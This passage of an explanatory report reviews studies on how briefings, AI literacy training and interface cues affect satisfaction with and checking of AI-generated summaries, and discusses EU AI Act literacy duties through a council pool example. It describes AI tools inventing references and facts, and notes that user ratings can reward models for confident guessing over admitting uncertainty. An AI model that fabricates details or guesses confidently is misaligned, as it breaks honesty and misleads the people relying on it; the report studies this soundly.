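| Worse tool, briefing | 8 of 10 | 6 | 7.5 | −1.5 |

The briefing makes people happier with the better tool and unhappier with the worse one, because it has two opposite effects:

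*change in satisfaction = fall in expectation − points lost for extra errors noticed*

The net effect is 1.5 − 0.4 = +1.1 for the better tool and 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 for the worse one. The two effects cancel out at 7.5 errors in ten summaries. A researcher who tested only one of these tools would find a clear effect of briefing, but its direction would depend on which tool they tested. The least satisfied group also noticed the most errors, so it would be best able to correct them.

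Whether expectations matter more than quality depends on the particular briefing and the particular improvement in the tool. In this example, the better tool adds 2.4 points of satisfaction on average and the briefing adds only 0.3, because the worse tool makes five times as many errors. If the worse tool made 3 errors instead of 10, the better tool would add 0.3 points and the briefing 1.0. Ideally, the comparison would be between a briefing and an improvement that a company could actually choose from.

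As of December 2026, no published study of AI summaries seems to have this design, but there are related studies on other subjects. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which an AI model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed both affected their trust. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) describes a study by Michalco and colleagues, who showed players good, neutral or bad ratings of a video game before they played it. Good ratings made players more positive about a game that lived up to them, but players who had seen good ratings and then got an unenjoyable game judged it especially harshly.

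The table shows that a briefing does more for the better tool. If summaries worked like games, it would do more for the worse one, by sparing its users that letdown. Summaries differ because an error doesn't lower people's opinion of the tool until they notice it, whereas a dull game is dull whether or not the player looks for faults.

### Judging a system that did nothing

The most striking evidence that expectations matter comes from Kosch and colleagues' own experiments, in which people judged an AI that didn't exist. Participants rearranged scrambled letters into English words. In the first experiment (255 people after exclusions), one group read that the system would make the puzzles easier or harder based on their mistakes. A second group read that an AI would adjust the difficulty based on their stress, measured through a webcam, and a third group expected no adjustment. All three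 groups got the same 20 puzzles in random order.

Both groups that believed the puzzles were being adjusted agreed more strongly that the puzzles had adapted well (4.30 and 4.00 on a seven-point scale, against 3.54 for the third group). People who thought the system was responding to their mistakes also had higher expectations of their own performance than the third group, and rated their performance higher afterwards. The webcam story had no significant effect on either expected or perceived performance. All three groups solved about 70% of the puzzles.

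The webcam story worked better in a second experiment, where 75 people tried 40 puzzles with the supposed AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve about 24 with the AI and 21 without, and solved about 24 in each round. Even so, they rated their performance higher for the round with the AI. Experience lowered their ratings in both rounds by more than a point between the start and the end, but it didn't close the gap created by the description.

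Expectations probably matter most where quality is hardest to see. The people solving the puzzles couldn't see how they would have done without the AI, and a system that does nothing makes no visible mistakes. Marta can compare "eight weeks" with the notice, but if she never opens it, she is in much the same position and may be relying mostly on what she has heard about the tool.

A briefing also has to lower expectations before any of this can help, which may be difficult. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) had 64 people identify letters flashed on a screen, with and without another imaginary AI. Half read that the AI was "unreliable" and "risky" and had worsened people's performance and raised their stress, but they still expected to do better with it than without it. A follow-up with 95 people online confirmed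 that the negative description did not lower expectations.

If a briefing on summaries failed in the same way but still made people look for errors, it would reduce satisfaction with the two tools in the table by 0.4 and 2 points. Kocielnik and colleagues' gauge did lower expectations somewhat, perhaps because it showed people a number. But the two results may not be comparable, because people had probably already used software that misread an email, while few can have used an AI that adjusts the pace of a letter task.

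### Taking the errors out

*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tested whether people trust an AI more when it hides its doubtful statements. The participants, 148 employees of the researchers' own company, read ChatGPT's biographies of people they had mostly never heard of. On average, 43% of the facts in a biography were wrong. Each participant saw one of five versions, with a link to the person's Wikipedia page, and judged whether a statement about the person was correct.

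| Version of the biography | Trust in the system (out of 5) | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.22 | 78% |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% |
| Reliable parts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% |
| Doubtful parts removed | 3.87 | 86% |
| Doubtful parts made vague | 3.87 | 90% |

Removing or blurring the doubtful parts clearly raised trust, but it also made the summaries more accurate, because the hidden parts were the false ones. The first two rows are a better test of expectations. Those two groups read the same text, and one could see which parts to doubt, yet their trust was almost identical. So the experiment gives stronger evidence that quality affects trust than that expectations do.

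It also provides more evidence about trust than about use. People's stated wish to use the system ranged from 2.26 for the original text to 2.90 for the vague version, but the differences were not significant. The two versions with hidden content led to significantly better judgements than the version with highlighted doubts, but not significantly better than the original.

Do and Geyer relied on human fact-checkers to identify the false statements, and corrected the vague versions by hand. A program would miss some errors and leave them unmarked in a tidy text. Vague wording also leaves out useful details. "Mill Road pool will close for several weeks" is faithful to the council's notice, but the parents still wouldn't know when to come back.

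People may respond differently to the same information about errors depending on what they thought before. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), seeing scores for how factual an answer's statements were led people who had first rated the answer as inaccurate to trust the model more, and those who had rated it as accurate to trust it less. Their trust could have become better calibrated, but the ratings could also have shifted this way even without the scores, because people who give an extreme rating the first time often give a more moderate one the second time.

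### Seeing more of the errors

In the table, a briefing lowers the tool's score by making people notice more errors. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) produced a similar effect without a briefing. In the study, 560 Americans each rated nine AI answers, three of them correct, three slightly wrong and three badly wrong. One group saw only the answers, a second also saw three Google results for each question, and a third ran a search themselves.

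Both groups with search results gave the false answers lower accuracy ratings. They rated the badly wrong ones about 2.6 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.0 among people who saw only the answers. Ratings of the correct answers didn't fall, and they rose slightly among people who ran their own searches. But both groups also rated the model lower overall, at 3.34 and 3.33, compared with 3.55 in the group without search results.

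The answers were equally bad in all three groups, so the ratings probably fell because people saw the errors more clearly. Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that the extra reading may also have put people off. The drop was only about 0.2 points, and both ratings, 3.55 and 3.33, were generous for a model that got six of nine answers wrong.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) varied an AI tool's error rate and measured how this affected what people would pay to use it. The 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

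Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate, and cared only about the average payoff, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants also had to write the tool's instructions themselves, which gave them another reason to bid low. Quality mattered, but bids fell by only 6 cents when the tool's apparent value fell by 20.

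Nobody briefed these participants on the tool's errors before they watched it, so the experiment covers only half of the two-by-two design. Briefing half of each group would complete the design, at least for diagrams.

### Some errors cost more than others

Users react differently to different kinds of error, which an error rate doesn't capture. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people three stories in which a chatbot made a mistake and apologised. In one, it got the time of a restaurant booking wrong, apparently because of time zones. In another, it invented an academic reference, and in the third, it suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem-solving.

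The researchers report that people were more willing to use the chatbot again after it gave the wrong time than after it invented a reference or gave biased advice. However, they measured this by asking whether people would trust the chatbot's next answer. On a measure that combined anger with refusing to use the chatbot again, responses to the three mistakes did not differ significantly. The study also used only one story for each type of mistake, and a time-zone mix-up is easy to understand and forgive. A factual error without such an obvious cause might have reduced trust as much as the invented reference did.

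If the difference holds for summaries, Marta might forgive the wrong number of weeks more readily than the invented boiler, even though the wrong number causes the parents more trouble. A briefing might narrow that gap by explaining how AI comes to invent details. The apology study offers little support for this, because people generally preferred apologies that explained the mistake but had no clear preference when the mistake was an invented reference.

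In marketing research, *Socially (un)acceptable errors of AI* (Mueller, Kuester and von Janda, 2025) examines how consumers react to different errors by AI in general, not generative AI in particular. Their earlier working paper, *Off the Mark* (2022), separates technical errors, which come from a disruption in the algorithm, from social errors, which violate social norms. It also compares minor errors with severe ones. According to the Advertising Research Foundation summary *Explainable AI (XAI) Helps Minimize the Impact of Errors*, the type of error affects people's willingness to use AI, and a briefing that gives only an error rate leaves out the type.

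### A wrong answer or no answer

If people cared mainly about accuracy, they should prefer a tool that declines questions it can't answer over one that gives false answers to them. In a 2026 experiment, Nahar and colleagues had 599 people rate 18 AI responses. One group saw equal numbers of correct and false answers. In the other groups, the AI also refused to answer two or four questions, with or without giving a reason.

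People were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with refusals. They rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, so they weren't simply fooled. On a five-point scale, satisfaction differed by about 0.75 points between correct and false answers, and by nearly 2 points between getting an answer of either kind and getting a refusal.

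A short explanation, such as that the AI had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when the AI refused only twice. When it refused four times, the improvement was small and not significant. The groups did not differ significantly in their overall rating of the AI, even though people disliked the refusals. Participants did not have to act on the answers, and people who did might be more grateful for a refusal.

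In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) offered 74 people a choice between a plain ChatGPT response and a version with true statements bolded and underlined and false ones greyed and crossed out. People chose the plain version 60% of the time. When another 75 people knew they would have to judge whether a sentence was true, and wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong, 51% chose the plain version.

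Some of this is a matter of taste, since participants found the plain version neater. Some participants may also have been inattentive. Only 74% of those who chose the marked version answered the follow-up question correctly, even though the answer was on the screen. The statistical tests also treat each person's five choices as coming from five different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

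The same researchers asked other participants to choose between a confident false answer and an admission that ChatGPT might not know. Participants chose the false answer about 70% of the time, and a second group, who had to judge a sentence afterwards, chose it 68% of the time. The paper's breakdown of the first result by gender reverses the totals, but this is probably a labelling mistake, given how close the two results are. The second group rated the importance of ChatGPT giving only accurate information at 4.8 out of 5, so most of their choices didn't match the value they said they placed on accuracy.

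These preferences can affect the quality of summaries because companies use people's ratings to train their models. Both research teams warn that this could reward a model for guessing. A summariser trained this way might write "eight weeks" where a more careful one would leave out the length of the closure or tell the reader to check the notice.

### When errors become rarer

Briefings also go out of date as models improve. Suppose Marta learns from a briefing that one claim in nine lacks support, roughly the rate Xu and colleagues found for Google's overviews, and the company then cuts the rate to one in fifty. If she checks 30 claims, her chance of finding at least one unsupported claim falls from 97% to 45%. She may be pleasantly surprised by the tool, but she may also decide that the briefing exaggerated the problem and stop checking.

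The company could update the figure, but that would raise her expectations, and each remaining error might then disappoint her more. But Nahar and colleagues cite research suggesting that a run of good experiences can make people more tolerant of later errors. It is unknown which effect is stronger for summaries.

The remaining errors may also be harder to predict. Anthis and colleagues expected people to bid less for a tool that failed on easy diagrams than for one that failed on hard ones, because failing on easy tasks is more surprising. The bids were similar, at 23 and 25 cents. The researchers suggest that people can tolerate a strange pattern of errors as long as it is clear, as it was in this experiment, where all the failures were at one end of the difficulty scale. A summariser that makes one error in fifty claims gives its users few examples from which to learn any pattern.

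Different types of error also don't all become rarer together. In Oumi's test of Google's overviews, a model upgrade made wrong answers rarer but unsupported ones more common. After the upgrade, a briefing that mentioned only wrong answers would have overstated how common they were and left out the problem that was getting worse. If the next version of Marta's tool copies "six weeks" correctly but still claims that most local families are happy to travel, a briefing that taught her to check the numbers will direct her to the one correct part of the summary instead of the error.

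## What training beyond a warning achieves

A lesson can teach something that outlasts a list of likely errors, such as the habit of opening the source before passing a summary on. Researchers often hope training will do this. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends teaching people what AI systems can and can't do. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) predicts that students who know more about AI will check it more but use it no less.

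Trials so far show that training can change how people work with a chatbot, but no published trial seems to have tested whether it helps them catch false statements in summaries.

### Two hours in a French school

The most encouraging result comes from *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani et al., 2026), which tested a two-hour workshop with pupils aged 13 to 15 at a middle school in France. The pupils learned how language models produce text, why the answers can be wrong or incomplete, and why even a fluent answer needs scrutiny. They also discussed common problems in AI answers as a class.

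The pupils then practised in small groups. Each group got a goal and a draft prompt, and predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer. They tried it, judged the answer, and rewrote the prompt or continued the conversation if they weren't satisfied.

Two days later, 116 pupils used a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini, to work through six science problems that the workshop had not covered. Of these pupils, 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but nobody told the pupils that three of the six prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

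| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The clearest change was that pupils from the workshop were twice as likely as untrained pupils to ask the chatbot a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt. Their judgments of its answers also depended more on whether the prompt had been complete. Untrained pupils did about four points worse when they replaced a complete suggested prompt with their own than when they accepted one, but trained pupils had no such loss.

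The trained pupils were not, however, significantly better at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones (*d′* was 0.53 against 0.28). Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils to act on a problem once they had noticed it, which is the step where many warnings fail. The pupils' questionnaire answers about trust, usefulness and similar attitudes barely changed, and didn't predict how they used the chatbot or how well they scored.

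The one-point gain in scores is less convincing than the change in behaviour. Classes attended according to their timetables rather than by random assignment, and the researchers had no measure of how good the pupils already were at science. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test because of end-of-year scheduling, and if they were weaker than average, their absence raised the workshop group's average score. The comparison group had no other lesson in place of the workshop, so some of the trained pupils may have asked more questions because they could guess what the researchers hoped to see.

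The workshop also left out checking facts against outside sources, so it would help Marta more with the missing changing room than with the false "eight weeks". After the training, she might realise that she had never told the tool that one of the parents uses a wheelchair, and ask it again about access.

### Four minutes of reading

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a much shorter lesson and got a much less encouraging result. They randomly assigned 36 final-year students at Estonian secondary schools to read one of two texts. The longer text, which took about four minutes, explained how ChatGPT predicts text, showed screenshots of real hallucinations and gave tips for using ChatGPT well. The shorter text took about one minute and contained only the general introduction, which described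 ChatGPT's strengths.

The students then went straight on to eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Four of the solutions were wrong.

| | Accepted correct solutions | Accepted wrong solutions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short introduction | 81% | 56% | 25 points |
| Full lesson | 63% | 49% | 14 points |

Students accepted fewer correct solutions and fewer wrong ones, but only the drop in correct ones was statistically significant. These figures suggest that the lesson made students more likely to reject solutions of both kinds and worse at telling them apart, though with so few students the change in discernment may be due to chance.

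Puppart and Aru reasonably conclude that reducing overreliance is "not trivial", but their trial was too small to show that the lesson failed. Its margin of error runs from a 27-point fall in wrong solutions accepted to a 13-point rise. The trial had groups of 19 and 17 students, and given how much their results varied, it would have needed about 130 per group to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point fall.

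Earlier trials had better results. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and the rejection of good advice, and a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short caution about unfamiliar data reduced overreliance. Length doesn't explain the difference, because five minutes is hardly longer than four. Puppart and Aru point out that the earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT. Their students may also have known the main lesson already, since those who read the full text didn't feel significantly better informed about ChatGPT's limitations than the others.

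Students who took longer over ChatGPT's wrong solutions accepted fewer of them, which Puppart and Aru connect with research that attributes overreliance on AI to fast thinking. But students who took longer over the correct solutions also rejected more of those, so slowing down would not necessarily make students better at judging the solutions. Slower students may have been more doubtful, or they may have been trying to solve the puzzles themselves and getting stuck.

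Students who rejected a wrong answer also usually failed to find the right one. They rejected 69 of the 144 wrong solutions they saw, but chose the right answer in only 22 of those 69 cases. Correcting a summary should be easier for a reader who has the source.

### Safety cues for older adults

People who never attend a workshop might still learn from the product itself. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, surveyed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 and over and randomly assigned them to see one of two versions of a chatbot's answers. Both versions included an answer about a travel or service decision and an answer about poor sleep and tiredness.

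Half of the participants saw plain answers. The other half saw the same text with source labels underneath and a short panel. The panel contained a warning that the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for them, and advice to check authoritative sources or ask a professional. This goes a little further than "AI can make mistakes" because it includes what to do next.

The cues raised people's intention to verify the answers from 4.41 to 4.72 on a seven-point scale. They didn't detectably reduce understanding, and both groups got about 6.3 out of 8 questions right. People who saw the cues rated the chatbot slightly less trustworthy, but they were about as willing to follow its advice and use it again. This is close to what supporters of the tolerance view would want, but participants had no errors to tolerate because the researchers had written cautious answers without mistakes.

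The participants also saw only screenshots, so they couldn't question the chatbot or look anything up. Yu and colleagues did include one small test of behaviour, a "source information" panel that people could open after answering the questions. With the cues, 42% opened it at least once, compared with 27% without them. After adjusting for differences such as education, the researchers could no longer rule out chance. Even a clear increase would have shown only that people were curious enough to tap a label.

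The labels were generic, like "authoritative source A", and led to no real source. In a real product, they would be worse than useless if they made people feel that someone had already done the checking.

### Why knowledge may reduce the appeal of AI

Lessons about AI might also affect how much people want to use it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) report that 64% of 301 people surveyed online predicted that those who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives they asked at a European insurer said they would aim new AI products at better-informed customers.

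In two studies, people who knew less about AI tended to be more willing to use it or reported using it more. In the first, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test on AI and then rated how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from not at all (1) to handing in its text unchanged (5). Ratings were about half a point lower for every ten additional correct answers. In the second study, of 401 people, those who scored lower reported having used AI tools more often over the previous six months.

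Tully and colleagues argue that people who don't know how AI works are more open to using it because it seems more magical to them. Finding AI magical isn't the same as expecting it to be accurate. In a study of 1,000 people, those who scored lower on AI knowledge rated AI as less capable and feared it more, but were still more open to using it.

If Marta puts up with her summariser's mistakes partly because she is amazed that a machine can write at all, a lesson on word prediction may remove that reason. She might then give up the summariser over an error she would once have forgiven. But it would still save her time, which might be reason enough to keep it.

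We can't tell which from these studies, since they measured people's openness to AI rather than their reaction to a mistake. They are also correlational, so they don't show that teaching people about AI would make them less open to it. In the last study, with 1,006 people, the pattern held for tasks that seem to call for human qualities such as humour or emotion, but reversed for tasks that seem to need only abilities such as logic or calculation. People could see summarising a council notice as either kind of task.

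Companies may have mixed feelings about lessons that make their products seem less magical. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) notes that stressing the "magic" can win customers but may also lead them to overestimate what AI can do. Overestimating it would make them more likely to be disappointed.

### Feeling knowledgeable and checking less

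Vigilance, meaning how alert people stay to possible errors, is a different concern, because people who are comfortable with AI may be too sure of the work they do with it. In the first of two studies in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used ChatGPT to answer 20 logic questions from an American law school admission test. On average, they got 13 right but thought they had got 16.5. About 59% described relying heavily on the chatbot, typically by pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

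People who rated their own technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores by more, but didn't score higher. The same thing happened in the second study, where the researchers offered the 245 people using ChatGPT an extra 50 pence for an accurate estimate. In that study, people who claimed more technical understanding were also worse at telling which of their answers were right.

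A person who thinks nearly everything is correct has little reason to check, so this belief could undo some of a course's benefit. If Marta left an evening class feeling that she now understood AI, she might trust herself to spot a bad summary by eye and never open the notice.

However, the link is weak, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both studies, so self-rated understanding accounted for roughly 4% of the differences in overestimation. A group in the second study who worked without ChatGPT also overestimated their scores by about four points. Neither study gave participants a lesson, so the finding doesn't show that courses make people overconfident.

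How the researchers measured literacy matters even more. Tully and colleagues tested what people knew, while Fernandes and colleagues asked people to rate themselves. People who overestimate their performance on logic questions may well overestimate their knowledge of AI too, and that alone could produce the correlation. Fernandes and colleagues recognise this problem. Because the measures differ, the two findings may also describe different people, so together they don't show that AI-literate users are both unenthusiastic and overconfident.

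A habit of depending on AI may threaten vigilance more directly than knowledge does. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) gave 338 people AI-written health information next to its source text. Those who reported depending more on AI showed a smaller difference in trust between correct and incorrect versions.

### Which ingredients matter

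Clerc and colleagues gave pupils an explanation, a discussion of faulty answers and guided practice in an afternoon's worth of teaching, so their results can't show which part helped. Puppart and Aru likewise put an explanation, real examples and tips into one text, and Yu and colleagues combined source labels with advice.

Explanation is the easiest part of training to test alone, and researchers have tested it most often. Spearing and colleagues' explanation of why AI makes things up slightly lowered trust but didn't reliably protect people from a misleading article. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the role of a language model being trained, while 133 did a different activity. Both activities covered AI's limitations, and trust fell by about the same amount in both groups. The role-players rated their own AI literacy about 0.6 standard deviations higher. Acting out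 how a model learns therefore made people feel more knowledgeable, but didn't clearly make them warier than the other activity did. That isn't obviously an improvement if Fernandes and colleagues are right about self-rated knowledge. The study was about resisting persuasion rather than finding errors.

None of these trials tested practice with real errors separately from explanation. That practice may be the most valuable part of training, because a learner who has missed an invented detail once knows how ordinary it looks. But seeing errors is not enough alone. Most of Vicente and Matute's unwarned participants noticed some errors, and the group still often followed faulty advice.

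*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback on its own in an experiment with 704 participants. The feedback was metacognitive, meaning it concerned people's awareness of their own thinking, and didn't tell them which errors they had missed. One group worked without AI, and the other four used it with feedback, with a reward for effort, with both, or with neither. The researchers report that the feedback reduced how much thinking people handed over to the AI, but didn't make them significantly better at predicting their scores on a final test or at sensing which of their answers were right. Participants in all five groups underestimated their scores on average, so using AI doesn't always make people overconfident.

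Researchers can't randomly assign domain knowledge, so they compare people who have it with people who don't. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a pretend AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Expertise helped a lot, but the very experienced radiologists still rated more than half of these mammograms incorrectly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a smaller study of 20 radiology residents, also found that those at the higher training level were much less likely to make errors by following the AI.

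Wrong advice from a language model can lead people to abandon a correct answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model's help. Those who had been right alone resisted the model's wrong advice about 65% of the time. They resisted it 92% of the time when none of the cited sources seemed to support it, but only 35% of the time when at least one did. Supporting sources also made physicians who had been wrong more willing to accept good advice, so citations can help as well as harm. These results suggest that training should teach people to read the cited passage closely, not just to look for a citation.

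People who know the subject can also notice what a summary leaves out. A parent who had already taken a wheelchair to Eastfield pool would notice that the summary doesn't mention the steps in the changing room. She couldn't have learned about those steps from a lesson on language models.

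## What AI literacy programmes should aim for, and who should catch the errors

Schools and employers already teach people about AI errors, with little evidence about which lessons work. They also have to decide what the lessons are for. A council might want its staff to keep using a summariser that makes some mistakes, or to catch the mistakes before residents read them. A lesson designed for one aim may do little for the other.

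### What employers have to do

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that develop AI systems (providers) or use them in their work (deployers) to teach their staff about AI. A council that uses an AI tool to summarise its meetings is a deployer.

The first of the article's two versions is in the European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024), and the current one is in the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

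| | Original, from 2 February 2025 | Current, from 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff, to the organisation's "best extent" | "Take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff |
| Results for each person | Not mentioned | No need to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual" |
| What to consider | What staff already know, where they will use the AI, and whom it will affect | The same |
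| Help from the authorities | Not mentioned | The Commission and member states must support employers, and the AI Board must adopt recommendations |

Both versions also cover others who operate or use AI on the organisation's behalf, such as contractors, but not residents who only read the council's summaries.

The November 2025 proposal would have gone further and replaced the duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The final regulation kept a duty but made it easier to meet. Lawmakers explained that strict obligations didn't suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller companies. KI-Campus, a training provider with an obvious interest in the matter, welcomed the outcome as pragmatic in *EU AI Act* (2026).

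An inspector could in principle ask under the old wording whether a council's staff knew enough, but would now ask what the council had done to help them learn. The practical difference may be small, because even the old duty was vague about results. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from before the amendment, said that employers didn't have to measure what their staff knew. National authorities were due to start enforcing Article 4 in early August 2026, about a week after the weaker version took effect.

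In the same answers, the Commission said that staff who use ChatGPT to translate or to write advertisements should be told about its specific risks, "for example hallucination". It also warned that asking staff to read a tool's instructions might not be enough. So it expected more than a disclaimer, but it didn't say whether staff should learn to tolerate hallucinations or to catch them.

Official advice on that is still limited. The AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act, heard about national literacy projects when it met on 18 November 2026, but the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) mentions no adopted recommendations on literacy. Employers can look for ideas in a public collection of more than 40 training initiatives, though the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy* states that inclusion is neither an endorsement nor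 an evaluation.

### What pupils and officials learn

Schools have more precise wording to work with. In June 2026 the European Commission and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that also runs international school tests, launched the final version of their AI literacy framework for primary and secondary education. One of the competences in OECD / European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026) is to "evaluate whether AI outputs should be accepted, revised or rejected". It has three levels:

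- At the basic level, pupils understand why they should verify AI output and how they could do it. For example, they compare an AI tool's solution to a maths problem with the method their teacher showed them.
- At the intermediate level, they verify output against trusted sources. In one exercise, they plan a tourist's visit to their home town and check whether the AI's restaurant tips are outdated, inaccurate or hallucinated.
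- At the advanced level, they justify their decision to accept, revise or reject an output. They might check several AI accounts of a historical event against primary or secondary sources and argue for including one of them in a report.

This is a better aim than either patience or suspicion, because a pupil who accepts or rejects everything fails. The word "revised" also makes correcting errors part of the skill, which most of the experiments on warnings never measured. Requiring reasons makes it harder for a pupil to pass off a lucky guess as judgement.

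The framework is weaker on summaries. An exercise on choosing tools gives AI for summarising and search engines for research as examples of a good match. That is reasonable advice, but a pupil could conclude that summaries are the safe use of AI and need less checking. A simple exercise with a faulty summary and its source, like the notice about Mill Road pool, would correct that impression.

AI literacy programmes should not aim for continued use either. Announcing the framework in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, Hillary Rowe (2026) writes that pupils should also learn when not to use AI, since refusing it can be a responsible choice. Many more schools may soon take up these ideas. On 19 November 2026 EU education ministers approved conclusions on teaching people of all ages to use AI critically and responsibly. They urged member states to draw on existing EU frameworks for their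 curricula, according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for AI literacy at every level of education and work* (2026).

The European Commission's training for its own staff is one official example of AI literacy training for adults. In its answers on Article 4, the Commission describes separate learning packages for general staff, managers and developers, with each course marked as essential, highly recommended or recommended. Staff can also find training for each AI tool and attend regular question-and-answer sessions. The Commission doesn't say whether anyone practises finding errors.

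The Government of British Columbia's *How to review generative AI outputs* is guidance rather than a course, but it covers output in more detail. It says that tools like Copilot Chat can save time, but that the information they produce isn't always accurate, complete or appropriate to share. The advice on reviewing that information comes under the heading "Own the process", which strongly suggests that users should do the checking.

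### Patience, vigilance or better tools

Kocielnik and colleagues, who built the error-prone meeting assistant, are the clearest supporters of realistic expectations. They wanted designers to prepare people to accept an imperfect AI. Educators tend to combine this aim with caution. Michael Rowe, in *Learning AI primarily through use*, wants students to keep "appropriate scepticism while remaining open to genuine assistance". On this view, abandoning a useful summariser after one wrong date is as serious a misjudgement as believing everything it writes.

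Others put vigilance first. Kari Kivinen of the European Intellectual Property Observatory, quoted in the OECD / European Union framework, says that engaging with AI demands the ability to challenge its outputs and identify misinformation. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes an "accuracy paradox", in which a more accurate system looks more authoritative and so encourages people to rely on it uncritically. Teaching people to tolerate errors could make this worse. A clerk who has learned that the tool makes only occasional mistakes has a defensible reason to stop checking for them, and colleagues may come to treat errors in the minutes as normal.

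That last step is only a fear, since nobody seems to have tested whether lessons in tolerance make errors seem normal. Supporters of realistic expectations can also reply that vigilance is tiring, and that staff who have to check every sentence may stop using the tool or keep using it without checking. Supporters of vigilance can answer that a clerk's satisfaction with the tool doesn't help a resident who turns up on the wrong day because of an uncaught error. The two sides don't address each other by name, and they could agree on a clerk who expects errors, fixes them and keeps using the tool. They disagree about what the clerk should put first with only ten minutes and not enough time to do everything.

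A third group focuses on the companies instead. Li and colleagues want regulation to take account of the "asymmetries between system and user", and they point out that the confident wording of model outputs can mislead professional experts. They are writing about regulation rather than training, but their argument also applies to briefings. If a company can release an unreliable summariser and tell users to check everything, users have to do the quality control for a tool they can't change.

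Li and colleagues also mention noyb, a campaign group that has taken on AI companies over inaccurate output. In one case they describe, a Norwegian man asked ChatGPT what it knew about him, and it invented a story that he had murdered his children. He didn't need a briefing to know this was false, but a stranger who asked the same question might have needed one badly, and the man would have had no control over whether the stranger got it.

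Ng and Ng defend the opposite position in *The discipline of evaluation*, an opinion column. They argue that the user has to own the conclusion because the AI has "no accountability, and nothing at stake" if the answer fails. They say users should ask whether they would sign their name to an output before accepting it. This is a good test for a clerk, but it doesn't fully explain who is responsible for errors. The company that sells the AI does have something at stake, and it can do things that no clerk can, such as reducing the error rate or linking each sentence to the recording.

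At least one developer seems to accept some responsibility for catching errors. Microsoft's *Decide what to evaluate first*, part of its published design guidance, advises teams to start with the outputs that people act on. It also warns them against giving higher marks for extra detail that introduces "unsupported decisions, dates, or ownership". According to Microsoft's *Define good output quality*, a meeting summary should preserve what people said, and evaluators should first check its grounding, meaning whether the source supports it.

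Developers can't do all of it, though. A company in another country doesn't know that a councillor was joking, or that a missing sentence about steps matters to one particular parent. If Li and colleagues are right about the paradox, summaries would still need checking even if they became more accurate. It makes sense to give each task to whoever can do it most easily. The developer can make errors rarer and easier to trace, the council can keep the recording and allow time for checking, and the clerk can compare the summary with the recording. Article 4 covers who has to arrange training, but not who has to check a given summary. A briefing that makes the clerk responsible for checking shifts the burden unfairly if the clerk lacks the time or the recording.

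### Two briefings for one council

Suppose the council that runs Mill Road and Eastfield pools introduces AI summaries of its committee meetings. The recording of one meeting contains this exchange, shortened here:

> Councillor Shah said she would like a ramp to the changing room at Eastfield before the summer. An officer warned that it might need planning permission. The committee asked officers to work out the cost and report back in May.

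The AI tool writes:

> The committee agreed to install a ramp to the changing room at Eastfield before the summer. Councillor Shah will lead the work.

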